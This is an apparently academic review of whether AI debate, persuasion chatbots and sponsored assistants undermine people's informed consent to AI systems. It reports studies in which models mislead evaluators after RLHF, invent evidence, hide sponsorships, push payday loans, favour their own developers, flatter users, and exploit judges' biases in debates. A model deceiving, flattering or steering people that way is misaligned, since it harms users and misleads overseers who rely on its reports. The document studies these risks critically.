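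The evidence doesn't establish that the benefit of debate transfers to related questions. The researchers suggest that it does, because 58.4% is almost the same as the 57.6% in the main debate condition. But the confidence interval for the 58.4% runs from 49% to 67%, which includes chance, and the test against chance gave p = 1.0 after correction for multiple comparisons. That correction is strict, so the result doesn't show that transfer failed either. The confidence interval for the difference between the two conditions runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so much of the benefit could be lost on related questions.

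The before and after figures also come from different questions, so accuracy could have risen only because the later questions were easier. A group that answered the later questions without reading a debate would have provided a baseline.

Someone arranging a debate to support consent should therefore assume that it helps only with the claim debated. This gives whoever picks the claim a good deal of power. An employer could have two models debate whether its software analyses facial expressions. The debate could lead to the correct answer, that it doesn't, without affecting the applicant's belief that the software treats all accents equally.

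### Panels of judges

If single judges are unreliable, several together may do better. Suppose that each of three judges has a probability p of being right and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is right with a probability of

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

At p = 0.6, the majority vote of three judges is right 65% of the time, and that of seven judges 71%. But when judges are usually wrong, majority voting lowers accuracy. People with a mistaken prior belief were right 44% of the time after a debate. At p = 0.44, the majority of three is right only 41% of the time and the majority of seven 37%.

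Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern in 72 groups of three. They formed the groups after the experiments, from people in three of the experiments who had read the same debate, and calculated how each group would have voted. The members never met or voted together. Majorities were right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. With votes weighted by the judges' stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards, the best result in any of the human experiments.

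The result depended heavily on the group members' prior beliefs. With weighted voting, groups reached 86.1% after the debate when most members held the correct general belief, and 44.4% when most held the mistaken one. A company choosing a panel to assess its own system could therefore influence the verdict without changing the debate.

Weighting judgements by confidence can help only if confident judges are right more often, and to some extent they were. In the science debates, judges in the main debate condition and the discussion groups were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 74.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left just 27.6% of the judgements. In the story debates, a similar filter raised accuracy to 94% and kept far more of the judgements.

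Discussion made people more confident but did not clearly improve their accuracy. In one experiment, participants read a debate and then discussed it in small groups, with one of the researchers as a neutral coordinator. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another experiment, participants deliberated with two AI models, one on each side, without knowing whom they were talking to. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance, and their confidence also rose.

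These discussions lasted only three to ten minutes. The participants had all read the same 600-word debate, so they had less to tell each other than members of the Vienna focus groups, who could find things in the information sheets that others had missed. For a factual question like this, collecting private votes is cheaper than holding a discussion and, on this evidence, at least as accurate.

### How a mistaken belief helps a dishonest debater

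A mistaken belief can make a judge wrong even if she weighs the evidence perfectly. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that a true claim is true. The honest debater then presents evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Her odds rise from 0.2/0.8 to three times that, and her new probability is

$$\frac{0.25 \times 3}{1 + 0.25 \times 3} \approx 0.43$$

She has moved a long way towards the truth but still decides for the liar. With the same evidence, a judge who started at 50% would have reached 75%. The first judge needs more evidence, and a second piece of the same strength would take her to 69%.

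Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs and discount what doesn't, makes the judge slower to change her mind. If she treats the same evidence as only 1.5 times as likely if the true claim is right than if it is wrong, one piece raises her confidence in that claim from 20% to 27%, and a second raises it to 36%. The honest debater may run out of turns before persuading her.

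Recchia and colleagues observed something like this when people checked an AI model's work. In their main experiment, 106 British freelancers answered up to 48 questions each on surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and translation from Lojban, an invented language. They gave their own estimate, saw an answer from GPT-4, spent about 20 minutes researching it online and gave a final estimate. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half also received questions that GPT-4 had suggested to help them check its answer.

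Participants who got the suggestions were right 73% of the time, and the others 74%. Neither group did better than someone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers, which were right 75% of the time. Doing research still made participants more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones, and several explained that they had found nothing to contradict those answers. One reported seeing "no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

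Some of this was reasonable. If an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research would expose 30% of wrong answers and never cast doubt on right ones, then finding nothing should raise the estimate to

$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.7} \approx 0.81$$

People can't easily tell how good their own search was, and finding nothing after a poor search means very little. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong would steer a layperson towards the right answer. Participants still moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so they weren't simply ignoring what they found.

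Debate should help here because the opponent has a reason to point out the contradiction that a layperson would miss. In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, arguments for both answers helped people when the model was wrong. But the judge still has to notice the contradiction and believe it. Among the debates about stories run by Michael and colleagues that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater in 38%, and the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition the judge held in 29%. AI judges make similar mistakes. Kenton and colleagues read 12 failed debates about logic puzzles and attributed 11 to the judge's reasoning errors, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw.

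Occasional lapses by different judges tend to cancel out over many debates. Predictable errors are more dangerous because a debater can plan to exploit them. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) contrasts real judges with an ideal one whose initial beliefs match how often things are true, and warns that debaters might learn to exploit flaws in a human judge much as they would a software bug. For example, if most applicants assume that software can't be prejudiced, a dishonest debater defending the interview program can say that it applies the same formula to everyone. This is true and seems to answer the charge of discrimination, but the formula can still give lower scores to people with an accent.

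Models already adjust to their audience without special training. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), an earlier paper led by Carro, had models choose which side of a subjective question to defend before a judge whose described views conflicted with theirs. They tended to choose the judge's side. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker had a significant advantage, so a deployer could help its own model by letting it speak last. The 2026 experiments avoided this advantage by having both debaters write at the same time.

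Debates don't always get worse when the debaters know the judge's views. Rahman and colleagues also tested AI judges that imitated the beliefs and backgrounds of the study's human participants. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew their beliefs and 77.3% when they didn't. Both debaters had the same information, so the honest one could also tailor its arguments to the judge.

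Judges may also accept wrong answers more often than they reject right ones. Elasky and colleagues compared AI judges across 20 combinations of task, models and procedure, and in 14 of them at least 70% of the errors came from accepting a wrong answer. If laypeople judging an AI system erred in the same direction, they would approve bad systems more often than they refused good ones, and the deployer would have little reason to object.

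In a theoretical paper that Carro and colleagues discuss, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) argue that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. A falsehood that appeals to a particular belief is less likely to persuade a jury whose members don't all hold that belief. Adding judges doesn't help if they all make the same mistake.

So far the evidence for diverse juries comes from AI judges. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges correct or false beliefs and had panels of them discuss the debates. In panels of seven made up of different models with different personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that may be due to chance. Outnumbered judges in these uniform panels gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, while those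 in the mixed panels gave up wrong answers more often. The mixed panels varied both models and personas, so it isn't clear which mattered.

It is also unclear how well a diverse human jury would withstand a debater trying to exploit it. The debaters in these experiments didn't know what their human judges believed, and they defended answers the researchers had written. A model trained to win approval for a product could search many half-truths for the one a given jury was most likely to accept.

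Choosing a diverse jury for a new AI system is also difficult in practice. The experimenters knew the right answers, so they could tell which beliefs were mistaken and make sure that neither side dominated. Nobody can do that for software whose error rate is in dispute, so organisers would have to guess which differences between people matter, such as age, experience of discrimination, or whether they work in the industry. They would also have to make sure the deployer doesn't choose the jurors.

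### From a verdict to a decision

Suppose a debate leads the Chicago applicant to the correct conclusion that the interview software rejects 12% of people who would have done the job well. She might still accept the software because she thinks human recruiters reject even more, or refuse it because she would rather have a person assess her. No judge's score could show which decision was better. Unlike the judges, she also has to weigh the error rate against other facts, such as how long the employer keeps her video.

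Some prior beliefs are not mistakes for a debate to correct. A job applicant may distrust assessment software because earlier employers treated her unfairly. If a debate shows that the software scores all accents equally, she has a reason to revise her expectations about accents. She may still object to being assessed by a machine at all, and that would not mean the debate had failed. An experiment on consent would need to record people's objections as well as their factual beliefs. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a loss of conviction for better understanding.

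Better verdicts also won't raise R if applicants can't afford to refuse. The judges had nothing to lose by deciding against a claim.

The high accuracy of AI judges does not make simulated applicants a substitute for consulting the public. In debates, the imitation judges built by Rahman and colleagues were right more often than the people they imitated, but they agreed with those people's verdicts only 66% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Even with perfect agreement, a deployer could only predict what someone would conclude about a claim, and she would still not have given permission to be recorded.

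A human panel could still help before the employer asks anyone to consent. If a regulator chose the panel's members and published the panel's finding on the error rate, applicants would start from a figure the employer hadn't chosen and wouldn't have to judge a debate themselves.

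## Experiments on how far AI conversation persuades people

Few people who have to decide about an AI system will get a panel or a debate. If they have help at all, it will probably be one chatbot, and a single AI adviser often misled the judges in the health experiments. Those judges had to decide what was true, whereas persuasion researchers measure how far a conversation moves people's opinions, whether or not towards the truth.

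### How researchers measure persuasion

A typical experiment asks people how much they agree with a statement, from 0 to 100. Software then assigns them at random to a chatbot that argues for the statement or to one that chats about something neutral. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the shift in agreement that the conversation caused, in percentage points:

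$$E = \text{average final rating}_{\text{persuaded}} - \text{average final rating}_{\text{control}}$$

Suppose the statement is that employers should be free to score interviews with AI, and both groups start with an average rating of 40. If the persuaded group ends at 54 and the control group at 42, the effect is 12 points. The control group matters because some people change their rating even when nobody has argued with them. A 12-point effect could come from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a lot, so it doesn't mean that 12% of people changed sides.

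The measure also doesn't show whether people learned something or were just led to agree. Suppose half of all interview software is acceptable by applicants' own standards, and 60% of applicants agree to either kind. One chatbot raises agreement to 80% for both kinds. Its persuasive effect is 20 points, but R is still 1. Another chatbot explains the software so well that 90% agree to the acceptable kind and 30% to the unacceptable kind. R rises to 3, but average agreement is still 60%, so a persuasion experiment would record no effect. A large effect isn't always a bad sign either, because if everyone had underrated a good system, an honest explanation would move them all in the same direction.

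### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message, and between 36% and 42% of the conversations' effect remained a month later.

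Instructions considerably affected how persuasive the models were. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by 8.3 points, while those told to focus on facts and evidence shifted it by 10.6 points, or 27% more. Models told to use moral reframing or deep canvassing, two techniques from human campaigning, did worse than those told only to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual never added more than one point.

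Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by as much as 51%. In the most successful method, researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, this model picked the draft with the highest predicted effect from at least 12. The method raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers estimated that using ten times as much computing power for a model's general training would add only 1.6 points.

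An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of human professionals, judged 81% of the models' claims accurate. But accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose. With the instruction to concentrate on facts, only 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the average conversation contained 22.1 checkable claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. Across all conditions, it contained 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. That is roughly

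$$22.1 \times 0.297 \approx 6.6 \quad \text{compared with} \quad 5.6 \times 0.16 \approx 0.9$$

inaccurate claims per conversation.

The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore lean towards seeing inaccuracy as a by-product of making models more persuasive. If so, a deployer could end up with a misleading chatbot without meaning to, just by trying out several versions and keeping the one that won the most agreement.

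### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The first three experiments were about UK policies.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead in points |
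|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Coached debaters against a slowed AI | 0.0 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their results improved slightly, but the improvement could be due to chance.

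The gap closed only when the researchers limited the AI to replies of about the same length and speed as the debaters'. Without those limits, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. With them, the AI did no better than the coached debaters (95% confidence interval for the difference, −1.7 to 1.6 points).

The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and across the experiments the number of claims was closely related to how far people moved. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters were as persuasive as the slowed AI with fewer than half as many claims. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to their conversations, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of four or five.

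Some of the largest differences were among people who initially opposed the policy. After talking to the AI at full speed, 48% of them supported it, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different human groups. Some would probably have crossed the midpoint into support anyway, so the gap between AI and humans is more informative than the 48% alone. A deployer would most want to persuade these initial opponents, since people who already approve will mostly agree without a chatbot.

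### What so many claims mean for consent

Thirty-seven claims in a typical 14-minute conversation is about one every 23 seconds. A patient deciding whether to consent to an AI scribe couldn't check claims at that rate. If 19% of them were inaccurate, as in the 2025 experiments, she would read about seven inaccurate claims without knowing which they were.

In the 2026 experiments, too, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people thought it had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. So a clinic that asked patients whether they had found its chatbot informative would learn little about whether what it told them was accurate.

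Even if the chatbot were accurate, it could still give people too much information. It could make 30 true statements about convenience and security before mentioning that recordings stay on a server for a year. People in the Vienna study also struggled with a large amount of accurate information.

Shorter and slower replies might help, but people rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned from it. Nobody tested what they had learned, so the limit may have removed useful information or only the feeling of being informed.

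Agreeing with a policy in a survey is also different from signing a consent form. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that the conversations that changed attitudes most were not those that changed behaviour most, and that supplying information affected only attitudes. AI can still influence what people do. In the last experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. These figures can't predict how many patients would agree to a recording, because patients have more at stake than a pound.

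### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

A persuasive chatbot would threaten consent less if true claims were much easier to argue for than false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this on 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI model then argued either for or against the theory. The experiments had no control group that discussed an unrelated topic, but earlier experiments with the same method found almost no change in belief among people who did.

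The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o:

| Version | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, with an instruction to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. Yet with the first two versions, the AI raised average belief in the theories when told to argue for them about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against them. Truth had some advantage, because arguing against a theory more often produced very large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

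The instruction to be truthful reduced the model's success at promoting theories by roughly two-thirds but barely changed its success at refuting them. Part of the reason is that in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, the model didn't really argue for it. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard model's.

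The rest came largely from paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. A clinic's chatbot could truthfully tell a patient that her recording is encrypted and that no employee will listen to it, but leave out that the vendor's software will analyse it for a year. Fact-checking the chatbot's statements would not catch this omission. An instruction to be truthful is an easy and worthwhile safeguard, but it would have to cover the overall impression as well as each sentence.

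In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude was at least as persuasive as Gemini, though 41% of its claims were false compared with 89% of Gemini's, which again suggests that lying isn't what makes these models persuasive.

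Corrections worked well. After the conversations that promoted a theory, participants learned that the AI had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted the AI's false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, ending below its starting level. But the researchers knew which claims were false and corrected them immediately. A job applicant would need someone to correct false claims before she agreed, and that person would also have to know which true statements were misleading and answer those.

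### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Nearly all of these studies paid people to have the conversation. In everyday life, someone may never raise the subject a chatbot has been told to argue about. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, one group's chatbot spent the next eight weeks arguing against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

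The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The single open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). These figures count people who would switch between supporting and not supporting the payment, so they aren't directly comparable with shifts on a 100-point scale. A broader measure of attitudes did show a small effect of the covert persuasion, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

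Part of the explanation is that the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen, 40% of the group never came across it. But people whose conversations gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject weren't persuaded more. The covert mentions were also brief, at a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open condition. Users still rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

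Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies. Their conclusion is convincing for elections but offers little reassurance about consent. A clinic raises the subject of AI scribes itself when it asks a patient for consent. The patient is also less free than a voter to ignore the conversation, and she has to decide soon after it. The single open conversation is therefore the closer comparison for consent.

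Most of the effect wears off, so it matters more when people are asked to decide. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's effect on people who answered again five to ten months later had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A voter may have returned to her old opinion by election day, but a patient's signed consent stays in force until she withdraws it. A deployer could ask patients again after a month to check whether they still agree.

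### Training on human approval

A model could also become misleading even if no one instructs it to persuade. Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the chatbot's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people approve of wrong answers that sound right, the chatbot may learn to give such answers.

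*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that after a model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), evaluators approved more of its work, although it was hardly more often correct. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer about a long text, or ten to check a computer program. In one version of the reading task, they accepted 65.1% of wrong answers after the training, up from 41.0% before. For incorrect programs, the share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the few simple tests evaluators tried.

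Later work has weakened this evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training had cut the texts so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The model that scored the answers was not given the texts at all. The chatbot could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, only to sound correct. They re-ran one version of the reading task with full texts, a newer model and other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained rewards while becoming less accurate.

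They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or re-run the programming task, and they still consider the general risk plausible. The original researchers defended the missing information as realistic, because human evaluators often can't check a long source either. The 2024 result is now weak evidence about ordinary training.

However, the flawed set-up resembles a consent chatbot whose deployer has never released an error rate. Neither the chatbot nor the applicant who rates its answer has the figure. Training the chatbot on her ratings wouldn't reward it for being right about the error rate, and she might rate a reassuring guess higher than a statement that the figure is unavailable. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some support for this worry. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers got the top satisfaction rating, but in one set of tests it also made more unverified claims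 and more often misled people with true statements.

### When persuasion is a way of informing

Someone could reply that persuading people with true and relevant facts is just informing them. A doctor who tells a smoker about lung cancer may change his mind about smoking, and nobody thinks his decision is less his own. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI persuasion could leave people better informed, since it seems to work by supplying information. Luettgau and colleagues found that people's beliefs were no less accurate after talking to chatbots told to argue for one side than after talking to ordinary chatbots. And when GPT-4o talked people out of false conspiracy theories, it made their beliefs more accurate.

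The reply is right that persuasion doesn't in itself invalidate consent, since an explanation that could never change anyone's mind would be useless. But the reply covers only persuasion that is accurate and relevant, and the experiments show that chatbots can persuade without being either. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with changes of opinion as accurate ones, and a mostly truthful model still raised people's belief in false theories. Relevance is harder to check than accuracy because it depends on what the person cares about. Facts that count against the system are also relevant, and a chatbot meant to win approval has a reason to leave them out.

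A comprehension test would show part of the difference if it covered facts both for and against the deployment. If a conversation makes patients more willing to accept an AI scribe, and they can then name its benefits but can't say how long the company keeps recordings, the conversation has probably steered them. A stronger test would compare R with and without the chatbot, for both a sound scribe and a faulty one.

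Researchers could also tell people afterwards what the chatbot had left out or got wrong, and ask them to decide again. This comes close to Dougherty's question of whether the patient would have refused if she had known. The corrections in the conspiracy experiments were a version of this, and they removed most of the induced belief.

Another possible test is whether people can judge new cases without help. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people who discussed real and fake news items with an AI over a month. Accuracy rose by 21% with the AI's help, but by the fourth week people working alone on new items were 15.3% less accurate than at the start. This test matters less than the others for a single decision, because a patient can consent to one AI scribe without being able to assess the next, but it matters more for someone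 who has to decide about a different AI system every month.

Showing people a chatbot's instructions halved its persuasive effect in one experiment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. People who saw no notice moved 12.6 points toward the chatbot's position, and people who saw a label identifying it as AI moved 13.1, so the label made no real difference. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. A third group also read the chatbot's actual instructions, including the one to conceal its aim, and moved only 6.3 points.

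People may discount true statements once they know that the speaker wants something, so we can't conclude that half of the original effect was manipulation. Similarly, a longer consent request may frighten patients away from a well-run scribe. Revealing the instructions for both a sound and a faulty system would show whether the disclosure helps people tell the two apart or only makes them more suspicious.

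## Assistants with a sponsor, and proposals to make them loyal to the user

The people who write a chatbot's instructions, and others with a stake in the chatbot, can tilt its answers. Suppose a clinic wants to use an AI scribe and gives a patient a chatbot that explains it. She asks whether she has anything to worry about. The scribe's maker keeps recordings for a year and uses them to improve its software, the notes sometimes contain mistakes, and she is free to refuse. What the chatbot tells her about this may depend on whose interests it serves.

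| Party | What it wants | How that could shape the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The patient (user) | A decision based on what matters to her | Mentions the year of storage and her right to refuse early on |
| The clinic (deployer) | A quick yes | Dwells on the doctor's undivided attention and mentions refusal last |
| The maker of the chatbot's model (developer) | A good reputation and returning users | Plays down the maker's own mistakes, or agrees with whatever she seems to think |
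| A company that pays for promotion (advertiser) | A sale | Recommends a paid app for storing her medical notes |

Every sentence in these answers could be true. The roles can also overlap, for example if one company built the models behind both the chatbot and the scribe. Either way, the patient sees a single friendly answer and can't tell whose interests shaped it.

### Recommendations with a commission

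Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, describe seven situations in which a company's interests conflict with a user's. An assistant might recommend a more expensive sponsored product, interrupt a purchase to suggest one, or praise it unfairly. It might hide the sponsorship or a flaw in the product. It might send the user to a paid service for something the assistant could do itself, or recommend a service that is likely to harm them.

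Researchers tested 23 models, mostly with flight bookings. Each model acted as the assistant for a travel site that earned commission from certain airlines. Its instructions encouraged it to favour those airlines but let it decide. When a sponsored flight cost about twice as much as the alternative, 18 of the 23 models still recommended the sponsored one more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. All four now have successors, which may behave differently.

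The travel site could say that the models only followed its instructions. But the traveller didn't see those instructions, and a patient using a clinic's chatbot wouldn't see the clinic's either.

In another test, the user asked to book a particular flight that wasn't sponsored. Most models brought up a sponsored alternative anyway. When they did, they didn't disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and concealed the price 21% of the time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights, so fact-checking would not have caught the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 rarely described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user wanted, but it left out the sponsorship in 98% of cases.

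The models also treated users differently depending on how wealthy they seemed. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to users who seemed wealthy and 49% to users who seemed poor. But Llama-4 Maverick and Qwen-3 Next interrupted bookings more often for poorer users than for richer ones.

The most worrying results involved payday loans, which are short-term, expensive and can trap borrowers in debt. A user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the model had instructions to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models tested suggested the lenders at least 60% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did.

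Telling a model to put users first doesn't reliably stop it from favoring a sponsor. The instruction helped with many models, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when told to consider only the customer. A clinic that wants its chatbot to put patients first would still have to test it.

Advertising in chatbots is already widespread. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and its ads were available in 89 countries by October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. But *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit which found that ChatGPT shows ads below its answers, separate from the text. An ad placed there threatens consent much less than a sponsor whose wishes are part of the model's instructions.

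### Asking for a table

Users may be able to protect themselves. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. They also tried adding one of four short requests to the user's message. These are the shares of trials in which the models recommended the sponsored flight:

| Request added by the user | Open-weight models | OpenAI models |
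|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The table request also included instructions on how to choose. Much of the benefit may have come from those instructions, since naming the cheapest flight as the goal worked nearly as well without a table. A traveller can easily name price as the criterion, but a patient would have to decide how a year of storage compares with more attention from her doctor, which is the decision she wanted help with. Simply asking for independent advice, the request a layperson would be most likely to think of, worked worst.

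Maier and colleagues accept that the table request works only if the user knows to write it, and they recommend teaching such techniques in schools. But someone who doesn't suspect a sponsor has no reason to use them. The quality of the answers probably wouldn't reveal the sponsor either, since *Ads that Talk Back* reports that instructions to serve ads lowered a model's scores by only about 2% on certain benchmarks.

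She would also need to know what to put in the table. If the model leaves out the row on data storage, a patient who has never thought about storage won't notice that it's missing. A regulator could require consent chatbots to begin with a table, and could specify its rows. Patients would then get the comparison without having to know to ask for it.

The replication also confirmed the results on payday loans. The two OpenAI models promoted payday lenders in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. These counts come from a keyword search, so a few of the answers may have been warnings rather than promotions. Maier and colleagues argue that a comparison wouldn't protect someone in financial distress, who can't shop around. But they tested asking for a table only on flights. A table comparing the yearly cost of a payday loan with that of an ordinary loan might help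 such a borrower a lot.

### How models treat their own developers

A developer's interests could affect an assistant's answers even if nobody pays for a recommendation. The direct evidence on this is recent and limited.

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other AI models scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how favourable it was to the company in the story. The researchers then estimated how much more favourable each company's models were when the story was about their own company, adjusting for how bad each story was and how gentle each model was in general.

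| Company | Partiality towards itself |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba, Meta, Google | No clear evidence |

A partiality of 1 would mean a model that was entirely favourable about its own maker and entirely unfavourable about everyone else. Since the scores span four points, xAI's result amounts to about

$$0.148 \times 4 \approx 0.6$$

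of a point, and OpenAI's to about 0.14. A user couldn't detect a bias this small in a single conversation, and the researchers needed thousands of answers to measure it. In each of the four companies with a clear bias, the newest model was the least partial. That may be progress, or the newer models may have been better at recognising a test.

Bias can also affect which facts an assistant selects. In one task in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user had an offer of a better-paid but less interesting job, and asked only for research on how much interesting work matters. One relevant paper argues that employees can reshape a dull job. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. The model also tended to describe the paper as a stronger argument for moving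 when the offer was Anthropic's. A user who looked up the citation would find a real paper and no sign of bias.

OpenAI's models showed no bias towards OpenAI in this task, and Gemini was slightly biased against Google. Betley and colleagues developed their tests mainly on Claude models, so the results shouldn't be used to rank companies.

An assistant's loyalties may also depend on its name. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave older models lists of words and found that the models matched positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives. When told that they were a rival model, they mostly preferred the rival. A clinic that names its chatbot after itself might therefore unintentionally make it somewhat more loyal to the clinic. This is only a possibility, because matching words is very different from advising a patient.

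None of these studies had a model explain its own developer's product to someone deciding whether to consent to it. Researchers could test this fairly easily by describing the same AI scribe to a model under different developers' names and comparing which risks it mentions.

### Flattery without a sponsor

An assistant can mislead someone by agreeing with them too readily, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 38 American students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending it 90 messages each on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal dilemmas, with and without a profile summarising what a student's chats had revealed. With the profile, excessive agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but didn't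 change significantly for GPT-5.1.

A chatbot that flatters patients does not necessarily favour the clinic, because it would tell patients they are right whether they expect the scribe to be harmless or dangerous. Suppose 70% of patients lean towards agreeing before they know anything about the scribe, and the chatbot confirms everyone's first impression. Then 70% agree whether the scribe is sound or faulty, so R is 1.

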